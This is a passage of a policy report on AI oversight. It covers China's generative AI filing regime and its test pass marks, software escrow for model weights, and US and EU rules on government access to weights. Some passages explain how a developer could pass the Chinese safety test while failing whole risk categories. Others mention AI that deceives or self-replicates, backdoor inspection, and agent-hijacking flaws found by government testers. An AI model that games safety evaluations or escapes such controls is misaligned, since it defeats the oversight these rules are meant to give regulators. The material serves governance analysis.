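The guide covers only one city, and officials elsewhere may sometimes ask for more. Article 28 of the 2022 provisions also requires companies to provide "necessary technical, data, etc., support and assistance" (DigiChina's translation) when officials assess or inspect them. An official might use this wording to request access to a model's internals, but a vague power to ask for help during an inspection is very different from a routine duty to deposit weights. Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

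Whether filing gives officials access to a model's weights hardly matters for many Chinese models, because developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights that anyone can download. When a model's weights are private, filing lets the CAC keep a service off the market but doesn't give it a copy of the weights to run, alter or pass on.

### The test and its pass marks

TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, published the first detailed test in February 2024 as technical document TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates the final text. Some companies that have to pass the test helped write the standard. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

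Neither document is binding in itself. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and Jia Kai (贾), a public policy scholar in Shanghai, points out in *Clarifying the Logic of Algorithm Safety (Impact) Assessment* that the effect of TC260-003 depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors use it. Jia still considers it an important first step, because no national body in China had previously specified what an AI safety assessment should cover. Under TC260-003, companies were also to follow its methods and submit the results when they filed, so a company that wanted a filing number had good reason to treat the recommendations as requirements.

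Each company builds its own test material. It needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and three banks of questions. The main numbers are the same in both versions:

| What the company checks | Material | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | At least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions judged by people, and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
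| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, covering 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data | All of it | 4,000 items judged by people, and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% acceptable in the first sample and 98% in the second |

The 2024 version required two separate software checks on the answers, one with keywords and one with a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories). The 2025 version combines them.

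The 90 per cent threshold applies to the model's output before any filtering. If a company draws 1,000 questions, the model passes as long as the company's reviewers find a listed risk in no more than 100 answers. On the refusal test, a model may answer up to 15 of 300 questions that it should refuse.

A 10 per cent failure rate does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers and most users ask about other things. The live service also has filters that catch some of the model's bad answers.

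The bigger weakness is that the pass mark applies to the average score across all the risks. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain as few as 50 on the promotion of terrorism or extremism, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that answered all of these unacceptably but made no other mistakes would score about 97.5 per cent. A model that failed every question on four risks of this size could still score about 90 per cent.

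The refusal test may not close this gap, because neither version of the standard sets a separate pass mark for each risk. A bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on terrorism or extremism, so a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A model can fail to refuse 15 of the 300 and still pass, so it could pass even if it answered all 12. Provincial and national officials run their own tests and might notice such a failure.

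The company also writes the questions. The standard sets how many there must be and which risks they must cover, but not how hard they must be, so a company could choose questions it knows its model handles well. Officials see the questions in the filing and can ask the model others through the test accounts.

### Political content, consumer harm and severe misuse

The standard arranges its 31 risks under five headings: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical advice. These headings mix very different dangers. Pornography, for example, comes under the same heading as subversion. Regrouping the risks by the kind of harm involved gives a clearer picture, along with the smallest number of questions and keywords that the standard requires for each group:

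| Kind of harm | Listed risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions | Minimum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content and public order | Subversion; harm to national security or image; separatism; ethnic hatred; false and harmful information; other content banned by law | 6 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Harm to consumers, businesses and individuals | Violence and pornography; nine kinds of discrimination; five commercial violations; seven violations of personal rights; inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 24 | 780 | 1,100 |
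| Severe misuse | Promotion of terrorism or extremism | 1 | 50 | 200 |

Some risks fit more than one group. A ban on ethnic hatred protects minorities as well as public order, and "false and harmful information" could mean a fake cancer cure or an unwelcome report about an official. Even if one or two were moved, most of the listed risks would still concern ordinary harm to people and businesses. Those risks also account for most of the compulsory questions.

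The keyword minimums give more weight to politics. Each risk under the first heading needs at least 200 keywords and each kind of discrimination at least 100, while commercial and personal violations have no minimum. Companies decide how to allocate the rest of their 10,000 keywords and 2,000 questions, so the minimums do not show what a typical filing contains.

A model can't pass by refusing to discuss China, because it fails if it refuses more than 5 per cent of the questions sampled from a bank it should answer. The bank must cover the country's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. The model's answers must still avoid the listed political risks. The 2024 document went further and told companies to guide their models towards "positive" content.

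Severe misuse gets the least attention in the standard. The only risk it lists in that group is promoting terrorism or extremism, which is different from helping someone carry out an attack. An answer explaining how to make a nerve agent might count as a danger to national security or to people's health, but the standard does not require companies to ask their models any questions about chemical weapons, biological weapons or hacking.

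In a general clause, TC260-003 told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to consider whether a model could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The clause had no questions or pass mark attached, and the 2025 standard omits it.

The newer standard adds more on conventional security. Companies must inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, and monitor for attempts to steal data or manipulate the model. If a model runs on a phone, users must activate the service through an official channel, and the phone must hold a filter and keep safety logs. These phone rules extend the company's controls to a copy of the model outside its data centre, though they would not stop someone who extracted the weights and ran them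 without the filter.

CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### The lists in 2026

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing and 955 applications had completed local registration, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)*. Yicai's *CAC: 124 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in July and August* (2026) put the totals two months earlier at 1,112 and 731. Local registration, the lighter track, is growing faster. Local offices registered 224 applications in September and October, up from 133 in July and August, while new national filings rose from 124 to 133.

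These totals count services of many kinds, so they are a poor guide to how many frontier models China has. In July 2026, for example, the CAC published filings for seven services that run on phones, including Apple's (Yicai, *CAC Publishes Filings for Seven On-Phone Generative AI Services*, 2026).

Some of the announcements give the public little information. When Shanghai's total of registered generative AI services reached 211 in August, TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) noted that the source had not disclosed the names or functions of the 11 additions. However, the CAC requires applications to show which filed or registered service they use, with the model's name and number. Users can therefore trace a product to an official entry, which resembles the customer check that Hadfield and colleagues wanted from a Western registry.

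The CAC's lists may not keep up well with changes to services. According to its announcement, only one service had a change to its filed information in September and October 2026, although more than 1,100 were already on file. Developers surely altered far more than one service in that time. The CAC may be counting only changes to published details, such as a service's name. The 2025 standard calls for companies to reassess their models after important updates, but they do this internally. A filing number therefore shows that officials accepted some version of a service, which may differ from the version people use now.

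### Content control and frontier risks

Press reports support the view that officials care most about how models answer political questions. In July 2024 the Financial Times, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, cited people involved in the process who said that CAC officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot with large batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. This fits the written standard, which lists subversion first among its risks.

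Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reached a more mixed conclusion. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) found that controlling information was a central goal of all three sets of rules, but also pointed to their protections for workers and consumers. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), by Sheehan and Sharon Du, found that companies had to give officials considerably more information than appeared in the public entries. Officials can therefore learn about the technology through the registry even when their reason for asking is political.

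CSET describes an earlier draft of the 2025 standard as primarily an attempt to stop AI from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Its examples include sexual material, online abuse, libel, copyright infringement and criticism of one-party rule. Democracies also have laws against some of these, such as libel and copyright infringement, but the restriction on criticizing one-party rule is distinctive. A developer cannot make up for ignoring that restriction by protecting consumers better, because its filing number depends on both.

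The best evidence that Chinese authorities take frontier risks seriously is version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025. It discusses loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, and it creates no duty to file and no test that a model must pass. Five months earlier, the authorities had issued the national standard without the 2024 clause on deception, self-replication and weapons. Officials evidently know about these risks but have not yet changed what a company must prove to get a filing number.

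Later rules have mostly extended the regime to new products. In December 2025 the CAC published the draft *Interim Measures for Human-like Interactive AI Services*, which cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The CAC's latest list of filed services includes one such service. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a safety concern, but it has little to do with frontier capability because it can arise with a fairly weak model.

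The government has also restricted exports of personalised recommendation technology since 2020, and in October 2026 it published draft export controls on AI.

The CAC could bring frontier risks into the filing process without collecting any weights. It already receives an account without the additional filters, and it could require a bank of questions on weapons and hacking, with a pass mark for each risk. These tests would have the usual limits of judging a model by its answers, and they would come after training, when the developer is ready to launch. The government would also have to change what triggers a filing if it wanted to cover a powerful model that its developer uses only in-house.

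## How commercial escrow works and what it would take to escrow a model

Registries and filings leave the model with its developer, whereas escrow places a copy with a third party. Businesses have used escrow for decades, and Iron Mountain, a storage company, says it created the industry in 1982 to help firms protect software. *Investing in business continuity*, from the Society for Computers and Law, says customers mainly buy escrow to keep a product working if its supplier fails. The usual agreement gives regulators and the public no role, so using escrow for AI safety would require changing who receives the deposit and what they may do with it.

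### The ordinary agreement

A bank that licenses a payments program usually receives only the executable version, which computers can run but programmers cannot easily repair. If the supplier closed, the bank would need the source code to maintain the program, so it wants a copy held in escrow.

Source code alone is rarely enough for an escrow deposit. *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements Drafting and Negotiating*, a guide from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, advises that the deposit should let "a reasonably technical person" run, maintain and modify the software without the supplier. To do that, the deposit must also include build scripts, maintenance documents and any third-party software the program needs.

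Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* gives the supplier 20 business days to make the first deposit and requires a new one after each product release. According to SCL's *Escrow Agreements*, suppliers often argue that the customer should pay all the custodian's fees, and try to charge for updating the deposit because it takes staff away from paying work.

When a customer believes that a release condition has occurred, such as the supplier's insolvency, it asks the custodian for the deposit. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* describes a procedure in which the custodian then notifies the supplier, allows time for a dispute and delivers the material. The customer does not own the material but may use it to run and maintain its own system.

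ASIS's *With IT You Get Escrow* (2005) describes a company, Trans World, whose software developer went out of business. Trans World had paid for escrow and a thorough check of the deposit, and it had what it needed to recreate the program.

### How custodians check a deposit

Many custodians sell checks on a deposit at several levels. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* lists four:

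1. In an inventory test, the custodian examines the files and looks for build instructions.
2. In a compile test, it recreates the development environment and builds the program.
3. In a binary comparison, it compares the newly built files with those the customer is running.
4. In a full usability test, it runs the rebuilt program and confirms that it works.

Simpler checks cost little. EscrowTech charges $295 for a list of files with their sizes, types and cryptographic hashes, according to its *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification*. The hashes would reveal later changes to a file, but not whether the file was usable in the first place.

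At the other end, Escode's *Software Escrow Testing & Verification* describes a rehearsal in which a consultant watches the supplier rebuild the application and records each step in a guide that goes into the deposit. Escode also offers tests in which an outside developer or the customer's own team rebuilds the application, which is closer to what would happen after a release, when the supplier's engineers may have left. It can also scan the code for security weaknesses, so a custodian can be paid to inspect a product.

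The best-known figures on incomplete deposits come from Iron Mountain, which sells these checks. Its *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (April 2009) reported that 66 per cent of deposits were incomplete and 92 per cent needed further input from programmers. The company's undated FAQ repeats the second figure but raises the first to "over 76%" of deposits sent in for analysis, and adds that 38 per cent of verified deposits lacked any configuration or build instructions. A supplier directory gives a third figure, 80 to 90 per cent, which the company attributes to unnamed studies.

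Iron Mountain gives no sample sizes and does not define "incomplete", and customers who pay for an analysis may not be typical, so the true rate of incomplete deposits is unknown. It is probably not low, because a supplier gains little from preparing carefully for its own collapse, and a missing file causes no trouble until someone needs it.

### Two rules that require escrow

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, provides the clearest example of compulsory escrow. Registrars sell names to the public, and registry operators run the master database for each ending, such as .org. If a registrar failed and its records were lost, customers could struggle to prove which names were theirs.

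ICANN requires every registrar it accredits to deposit its customer records. ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024* (2024) requires all registrars to make a full deposit each week, and large ones to also send additions on other days. The registrar hashes each file, encrypts the files so that only the custodian can open them, and signs them. The custodian checks the hashes and signatures, then examines every record and fails the whole deposit if any record is faulty. It must tell ICANN within 24 hours whether a deposit was valid, faulty or missing.

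Several features make this workable. The records are plain text in a fixed format, so software can do most of the checking. ICANN offers registrars a custodian for free. They may choose another approved custodian, but not one that shares their owners, managers or staff. ICANN can also audit the custodians.

The deposit is useful because someone is ready to receive it. Registry operators have their own escrow duty, for which Lozano (2020) wrote a standard file format. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* lists three organisations under contract to take over if an operator cannot sustain essential functions. These organisations keep domain names working but do not provide extras such as web hosting. ICANN first used one in December 2017, when the operator of .WED could no longer provide its registration data service. It appointed Nominet, which runs .UK, and Nominet later took over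 .DESI as well.

The clause on releasing registrar data would be dangerous to copy for AI. A custodian must release a registrar's records within 24 hours of a signed notice from ICANN, and the specification does not require it to examine ICANN's reasons. ICANN may then use the data only to move customers to another provider. That seems reasonable for customer records, which are of limited use for anything else. But a safety regulator that could obtain weights this way would have nearly as much practical power as if it held them itself.

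Since April 2024, the *Master Direction on Information Technology Governance, Risk, Controls and Assurance Practices* (2023) from the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, has required banks and other large financial companies to obtain the source code of all critical applications from their vendors. Where they can't, they must arrange escrow or find another way to protect themselves against a vendor's default. Any escrow must include all updates and fixes.

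The central bank places the duty on banks, which it already supervises, so it does not have to receive or store any code itself. Banks can make escrow a condition of buying the software. The rule covers only critical applications and allows alternatives, so a bank need not abandon a good product because its vendor refuses escrow. But the clause does not require anyone to test the deposit, and "other arrangements" could cover many things.

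### What a usable model deposit contains

Weights are closer to a finished program than to source code, since nobody has to compile them. However, Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, points out that even published weights need a separate software platform to run them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists the architecture and auxiliary classifier models as things to protect besides the main weights. A custodian would need all of the following to restore a commercial chatbot:

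| Item | What it does | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with any adapters | Hold what the model learned | There is no model to run |
| Architecture | Specifies how to combine the weights | Nobody can compute an answer |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into numbered pieces and back | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
| Inference code and supporting software, in the exact versions used | Runs the model across many chips | Engineers must write a substitute, which may change the answers |
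| Safety filters | Screen questions and answers | The rebuilt service may answer requests that the original blocked |
| System prompts and tool definitions | Give the model standing instructions and access to other programs | The model behaves differently from the product |
| Configuration | Sets the randomness of answers and which model serves which users | Nobody can reproduce what a particular user saw |
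| Reference questions with recorded answers | Give the custodian something to compare | The custodian cannot tell whether the rebuilt system matches |

Depositing everything on this list would still leave gaps. If the chatbot searches the web or calls another company's service, the developer can deposit the code that connects to them, but not the websites or the service itself.

Kilpatrick Townsend's standard also includes the ability to modify the product. For a model, that could require the training code and data. Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Versus Proprietary AI Models* explains that developers normally withhold these even when they publish weights. An investigator who only wants to see how a model behaved could work without them. Without them, a company that had to maintain the model for years could fine-tune it but would struggle to build a successor.

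### Storage and memory

A parameter is one of the learned numbers, and developers often store each in two bytes. For a model with one trillion parameters:

10^12 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes = 2 terabytes

A 2-terabyte model fits on a single ordinary hard drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry it in about 27 minutes. If a developer deposited a full copy every week, as registrars do with their records, a year of copies would take up 104 terabytes, which a small data centre could easily store. The developer could also send the weights only when they changed, and send the much smaller prompts and settings every day.

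Running the model is harder because the chips need fast access to all the weights. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 2 terabytes of weights would fill 25 of them. The system also needs memory for the text it is processing. Four servers with eight H100s each would provide 2.56 terabytes, leaving 560 gigabytes for the text. One server with eight newer 288-gigabyte chips would also be enough.

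Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word. This reduces computation but doesn't save much memory, because the system must keep the other parameters loaded. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two would halve the memory needed, but the rounding can change the model's answers, so the deposit should match the version that customers use.

These costs are modest for a test. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, an illustrative price, 32 of them cost about $2,300 a day. A custodian could afford to load a frontier model and put the reference questions to it. Serving the developer's millions of customers would take vastly more hardware, and the custodian would need engineers who could run the software and a facility secure enough for the weights. (The danger of theft belongs with the security risks of stored copies, below.)

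### What escrow firms sell for AI

Several established firms now advertise AI escrow. Escode's *What is software escrow* defines AI escrow as holding the weights, training schemas and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) needed to rebuild a system. EscrowTech's *Technology Escrow Services* lists training sets, parameters, architecture and related software as materials that can be escrowed.

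Codekeeper's *AI escrow* gives the most detail. Its basic service costs $599 a month for one application, plus a $499 setup fee. Codekeeper copies the material daily and checks every month that the agreed parts are present. For $1,019 a month, customers also get up to four test rebuilds a year. The most expensive plan, from $1,799, keeps the chips and other hosting running and paid for while the customer recovers.

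Codekeeper says, however, that customers cannot deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider. A business that builds an assistant on OpenAI's or Anthropic's hosted models can deposit its prompts, workflows and settings, along with any fine-tuned versions it has the right to deposit, but the foundation model stays with the provider. After a release, the business might have to connect everything to a different model and test it again. The service is therefore most complete for smaller or openly available models and leaves out the ones that would most interest a safety authority. The clients Codekeeper showcases include Airbus and Bayer but no frontier developer.

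Codekeeper also suggests release conditions suited to AI, such as a steep price rise, a lasting decline in performance, or the withdrawal of a model without enough time for customers to adapt. The withdrawal condition could work against safety. If a developer withdrew a model because it had discovered a dangerous flaw, customers would be entitled to a copy they could run without the developer's supervision. An agreement would need an exception for safety withdrawals, and someone other than the developer would have to confirm the reason, or developers would use the exception to escape their obligations.

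A developer could also distribute encrypted weights and put only the key in custody. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a 2026 Agentic AI Foundation article by Imran Siddique, describes a draft specification for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. The developer and a custodian sign a list of approved software, and the custodian's system releases the key only to a machine whose hardware provides a signed statement, called an attestation, that the machine is running software on the list. In Siddique's demonstration, the system released a placeholder key to approved software and refused it to an altered version, but the test used simulated hardware evidence and no real weights. The manifest's terms cover where a model may run rather than what should happen after an accident. Siddique warns that approved software can still be unsafe, for instance if it includes a function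 for exporting the weights.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a more drastic use of keys, called model locking. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the developer could test the model but not deploy it until an oversight body supplied the key. This hardware-enforced licence reverses ordinary escrow, in which the supplier carries on freely and the customer waits for a release.

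### Release conditions for a safety purpose

The developer's collapse is the release condition that commercial escrow handles best, since insolvency leaves a public record and the custodian rarely has to judge whether it has happened. A deposit could keep a hospital's diagnostic tool running, but someone would still have to pay for electricity, chips and staff. In *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, a 2026 opinion article in Internet Policy Review, the researcher Claudia Koon Ghee Wee describes the failure of UKCloud, a British company that hosted public services. The government supplied £20 million in working capital while customers moved elsewhere. Wee argues that a transfer may also need encryption keys, licences and replacement capacity.

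Continuity may be the wrong aim for a frontier model, because the greater worry could be who ends up with the original weights. A liquidator might sell them to pay creditors, and releasing a second copy would not prevent the sale. A safety agreement would need either to control the sale of the original and name a successor in advance, much as ICANN does, or to allow an authority to have both copies destroyed.

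**A court orders release.** ICANN's (2013) agreement template for domain registries already includes this condition. The advantage is that a judge hears both sides before anyone opens the deposit. Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice in March, the developer replaces the model in June and the family sues in October. A dated deposit from March would let an expert test the old model, even if the developer had deleted its own copy. The expert would also need the prompts, filters and settings from that day, and the conversation log, which an escrow deposit would not normally contain.

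Court proceedings are slow, which matters little when the model is needed as evidence but a great deal in an emergency. The order should also limit where the expert can run the model and require the return or deletion of any copies, because otherwise a lawsuit over one conversation could put a frontier model's weights on a law firm's computer.

**A serious incident occurs.** The parties first have to agree on what counts as a serious incident. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic risk, based on casualties and financial damage, offers a measurable definition, but investigators may take months to establish that a model caused the harm. A developer could deny that the condition had been met if the decision were its own, while an authority deciding alone could open the deposit whenever it liked. An independent panel could decide within a day or two if the agreement replaced the usual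 dispute period with a very short one.

Ending an incident would take a legal order to suspend the service, since releasing the deposited model to investigators would leave the service running. Investigators could often begin sooner through structured access to the developer's machines, where the model is already loaded. The deposit would be more useful if the developer refused to cooperate, had lost its systems in an attack, or had changed the model since the incident.

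Such a condition could also discourage honest reporting, because a developer that expected to lose control of a copy of its most valuable asset after reporting an accident would have a reason to report late or describe the accident as minor. That incentive could be weaker if investigators ran the deposited model only inside the custodian's facility, for a fixed period and only to find the accident's cause. The custodian would then need chips, engineers and a tested deposit before the accident happened, and somebody would have to pay for them. A bank pays for escrow because it depends on the software, but no single customer has the same reason to pay for an investigation on behalf of the public.

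## Laws and bills that give governments access to weights

Developers can refuse to put their weights in escrow unless a law requires it. In the United States, two Senate bills would let federal agencies demand a frontier model's weights, and a third would require developers to give officials access to new models before release. None of the three has become law.

The earliest of these measures is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. In July 2026 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5061. Two months later he asked the Senate to pass a different bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues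 back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

| | S. 2938 | S. 5061 | AI Safety Board bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that are, or could become after modification, very good at tasks that seriously endanger security or public safety | New models from frontier developers |
| Recipient | Energy Department | National Security Agency (NSA) | The new board |
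| What developers provide | Code, training data, weights, running software and technical details | Access to the model, including weights and the files and software needed to run it | Access to the model |
| When | Whenever the department asks | At least 21 days before release | At least 45 days before release |
| Last recorded step | Referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 | Referral to the same committee, July 2026 | A senator's objection, September 2026 |

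### Weights on request

S. 2938 would let the Energy Secretary request weights, along with the other materials, if they were "necessary to carry out" a new testing programme. Developers would not have to deposit weights without a request. The department would probably decide for itself what was necessary, because the bill has no procedure for disputing a request and bars a developer from deploying its model until it complies. A company that deployed its model anyway would owe at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is a hundred times the fine for failing to register under the FRONTIER Act.

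The duty applies to anyone who takes steps to start a training run for a system above the threshold, so officials could ask for partly trained weights long before the developer was ready to launch. It also applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system. The small company in the earlier example, which fine-tuned another developer's open model, would therefore face the same demands and fine as the original developer.

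Once officials had the model, they would run classified tests, including attacks by specialists as skilled as sophisticated criminals, and give the developer a report. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had supplied everything the department requested could release a model that did badly on every test. Officials could still delay a launch, because the tests have no deadline and a developer cannot deploy while refusing a request.

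The bill contains no rules on where the department would store the weights, which staff or contractors could use them, or when it must return or delete them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill does not cover copies the department still has at that point. The Trade Secrets Act offers some protection against leaks by making it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, but it does not stop the department from using the weights itself.

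The Department of Energy would also be well equipped to use the weights. It owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and these laboratories have classified networks and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The department could therefore examine the weights better than an authority that can store them securely but has no engineers, and it would have more power in practice.

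Besides testing models, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering licences and the monitoring of AI hardware. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Nationalization would presumably need another law, but a developer that had handed over its code, data and weights would already have given the government most of what it needed to run the model without the company.

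LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the September 2025 committee referral as the bill's latest action. The sponsors revived their campaign a year later, after AI agents broke into public websites. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

### Weights before release

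S. 5061 would replace the request with a standing duty. Before releasing a frontier model, a provider would have to let the AI Security Center access it. The center is part of the NSA, which conducts electronic espionage and protects sensitive government networks. The duty would apply only to models put on the market, so it would probably not cover a model that its developer used only in-house.

The bill's wording leaves open whether the NSA would receive a copy of the weights. Providers must "make available" access to them, which could mean sending the files or letting officials work on the developer's machines. Other parts of the bill suggest that the NSA would receive a copy. It would run a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure, their software suppliers, independent experts and other federal agencies could try unreleased models. This would be hard to arrange on the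 developer's own servers. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm King & Spalding, tells developers to prepare for the "secure transfer of sensitive model assets".

The test-bed could let a water company, for example, find out whether a new model can break into its control systems, and repair them before criminals get to use the model. But it would also give many outsiders access to an unreleased product, with few rules on what happens to it. The bill requires a "secure environment" and lets the NSA restrict what researchers publish in order to protect classified or proprietary information. Its provisions on access and testing set no storage standard for the weights, no limit on the agency's own use of them and no date for deleting them. The bill explicitly exempts voluntary incident reports from public-records requests but does not do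 the same for weights, so developers would have to rely on general trade-secret law.

The bill is also vague about computing power. The NSA would have to use, as far as practicable, resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked 18 months before Warner introduced the bill.

The NSA could not block a release. It would share guidance, which developers could ignore, an arrangement King & Spalding call a "mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The bill requires only access, although Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described it as requiring government testing of the most advanced models. A developer could launch on the twenty-second day even if the agency had not started its tests. The 21 calendar days include about 15 working days, and the NSA would need some of them to get the model running.

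Developers might not know whether the bill covered them. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop the tests that determine which capabilities count as dangerous, but it could take up to 120 days after the bill became law to hold its first meeting, while the duty to give the NSA access has no delayed start. Until the tests were ready, each company would have to judge for itself whether someone "could" modify its model into a dangerous one, which is possible with many capable models. The bill also does not define "provider", so a cloud company that hosts another firm's open model might count as one.

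A provider that failed to give the NSA access on time would be fined at least $100,000 for each day its model was on the market without the agency's guidance. The bill sets no deadline for that guidance, so a provider that handed over the weights late could keep accruing fines until the NSA issued it. Before bringing a case, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to correct the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access.

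That remedy does not work for open weights, because nobody can recall them. A developer that published its weights without telling the NSA could never fully comply, but it might still escape the fine. The daily penalty applies to a model "controlled by that person", and the developer could argue that it no longer controls the copies.

A separate part of the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, keep a registry of frontier models. Providers would have to register before release, though they could contest the need to do so. NIST would decide what an entry contains. Providers could attest in their entry that they had submitted the model to the NSA's test-bed, but the attestation would not show how the model had performed. The daily fine for failing to give the NSA access does not cover failures to register.

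PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* shows the bill in committee, and AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* lists no co-sponsors. In July, King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

### The AI Safety Board bill

Warner's later bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Its board could set enforceable technical standards and security controls, whereas the NSA could only offer advice. Developers would have to have safety plans and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. The board would also have about 32 working days with each new model, more than twice what the NSA would get.

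Roll Call reports that developers would have to give the board access to their models, but it does not mention weights. Developers could comply by providing a test account, a set of tools on their own machines or a full copy. The board would have more legal power over developers than the NSA would under S. 5061, but it might have less practical power over their models.

On 29 September 2026 Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call, Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. His objections were about who would make the decisions and did not address custody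 of weights.

Other senators were already discussing a stronger power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could restrict even a developer's internal use of a model, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan.

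### Access without custody

Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific advisers.

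Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model for an evaluation "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It mentions source code but not weights. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" may be broad enough to cover some white-box tests, but the provider must give access rather than deliver a copy.

Under Article 78 of the Act, officials may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Neither S. 2938 nor the access provisions of S. 5061 contain a similar rule.

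A provider that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to notify the Commission of its model. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it. The Commission can therefore take a model off the European market without holding its weights, whereas under S. 5061 the NSA could hold the weights but could not delay a launch. But the European process is less suited to stopping a launch in time, because the Act does not require an evaluation before release and officials may have to review documents and hold discussions with the provider before they get access to the model.

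American and British government testers rely on voluntary agreements instead. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute has similar arrangements with developers. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release that autumn and winter. Pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary.

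Such access can go well beyond what an ordinary customer gets. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. CAISI had also examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It found two security flaws that could let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The flaws depended on the software around the model, so officials with only a copy of the weights would probably have missed them.

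The weakness of voluntary access is that a developer can refuse it or grant it too late. In November 2023, leading companies promised at a summit in Britain to let governments test their models. In April 2024, Politico reported that several had still not given the UK AI Safety Institute access before release.

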